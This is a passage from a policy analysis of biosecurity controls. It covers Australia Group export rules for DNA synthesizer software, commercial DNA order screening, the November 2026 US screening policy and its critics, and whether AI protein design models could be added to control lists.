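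In that rule, BIS explained that someone could use the software to make pathogens and toxins without first obtaining controlled organisms or genetic material. One commenter objected that the entry covered any synthesizer software "capable of" designing and building working genetic elements, whatever its main purpose. The commenter added that an exporter might not know everything its product could do. BIS answered that a control limited to software made for producing pathogens would have been far too narrow.

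These controls mainly affect exports to countries outside the group. Exporting the software to another member country generally requires no American licence, and a sale within the United States is not an export. Officials review the buyer before the sale, but the buyer may use the machine for years afterwards.

Export controls do not cover domestic sales, which is a serious weakness if AI mainly helps individuals and small groups. A novice who gets advice from an AI model may live in the same country as the DNA company, in which case the order would not need an export licence.

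### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists commonly order synthetic DNA online. A seller that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, institution and intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

An export licence depends on an item crossing a border, but screening begins with the order, so it also covers domestic buyers. The seller checks the exact sequence requested in every order, whereas a licensing office usually sees only the exports that firms bring to it.

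If one DNA company refuses a buyer, the buyer can try another, just as a buyer of chemical equipment can after a licence refusal. Many companies follow a common screening protocol through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the sale. Gammack's company sells DNA and screens its orders, so it would benefit if the law made competitors bear the same cost. Still, the problem he describes is real, and the same problem led exporting countries to form supplier groups.

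AI may also make screening harder, because comparison with known sequences works less well if a designer can change a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. The US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 from judging sequences by what they resemble to judging them by what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before that date, the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to apply the new standard.

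### Screening rules in 2026

The United States ties its screening rules to research money. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes an April 2024 framework that required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. The US government, working alone, thus needed 18 months to rewrite a screening policy, twice as long as the Australia Group needed for synthesizer software.

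The new policy is considerably stricter. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers to federally funded researchers must:

- screen every order of at least 50 units with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who their customers are;
- report orders that raise unresolved concerns;
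- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening tools by trying to get past them. Researchers who break the rules may lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers laboratories that make their own DNA. New benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, except for limited offline use. This regulates what owners do with a synthesizer after the sale, which an export licence cannot do.

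Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports criticisms that several biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require them to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finds some of the key wording vague and hopes that companies will choose to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for it.

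Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every company that sells to American or foreign customers. California is considering its own law.

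In an open letter republished by HEAL Security, the heads of major AI companies joined scientists and safety organisations in asking for mandatory screening. The executives' support is useful, but the rule would place most of the work on an industry other than their own.

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA sellers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding screening duties as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council.

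American rules might spread without an agreement between governments. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market could lead companies elsewhere to adopt screening. For example, a European company that wants orders from American universities has a reason to qualify under the new policy. Supplier groups rely on the countries that sell an item, but here the United States would use its importance as a buyer. The policy gives companies without federally funded American customers no reason to screen, and a malicious buyer may look for such a company.

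*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the laboratory trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting the first target could still leave almost a fifth of companies without full screening, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep malicious buyers from finding out which companies those are.

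### Adding design software to the lists

Biological design models are AI systems that predict the shape of proteins or propose new ones. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that AI could both make it easier for people to cause harm with biology and increase the harm that is possible. A chatbot that helps with laboratory problems mostly makes harm easier to cause, while a design model could increase how much harm is possible, probably for someone who already has considerable skill.

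The Australia Group discussed AI at its plenaries in July 2025 and June 2026. Members noted benefits and risks both times, but neither statement mentions a control on design models. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urges the group to prioritise the subject but does not propose a particular list entry. National rules do not fill the gap either. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a paper from a research hackathon, compared 18 American and British policy instruments and found them poorly suited to protein designs that nobody has yet physically produced.

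The 2021 synthesizer entry is the best precedent for listing design models because it shows that members can agree on biological software within a year. Requiring export licences for the most capable unpublished models would let officials vet foreign customers and set security conditions. At present, members must rely mostly on their catch-all controls to intervene.

But the group does not control software in the public domain, and its technology controls exempt basic scientific research. A new entry would therefore stop applying to a model as soon as its developers published it. Members could remove the exemption for these models, but this would not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and scientists would need permission to share the tools their published results depend on with foreign colleagues.

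It would also be hard to determine which models the entry covers. Synthesizer software is tied to a particular kind of machine, but a protein design model runs on ordinary computers, and the abilities that make it useful for medicines may also make it useful for toxins. The 2021 objection to the words "capable of" would therefore be much stronger here. China, as a non-member, would have no duty to apply the entry.

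A narrow control-list entry for unpublished models with a clear weapons use may be worth having, but a broad one would burden many researchers and barely delay a determined user. Screening synthetic DNA looks more promising, because a harmful design usually has to become physical material before it can hurt anyone. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a published model, a private one or no model. But it has to recognise unfamiliar designs, and Gronvall points out that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without synthesising DNA from scratch. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

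The Australia Group could also use export licences to support screening. One commenter on the 2020 proposal warned that if synthesizer software were easy to get, people could tamper with the screening built into benchtop machines. Members could agree to grant export licences only for synthesizers that block unscreened jobs, as the new American policy requires for federally funded buyers. Each government would still need its own law for machines sold domestically.
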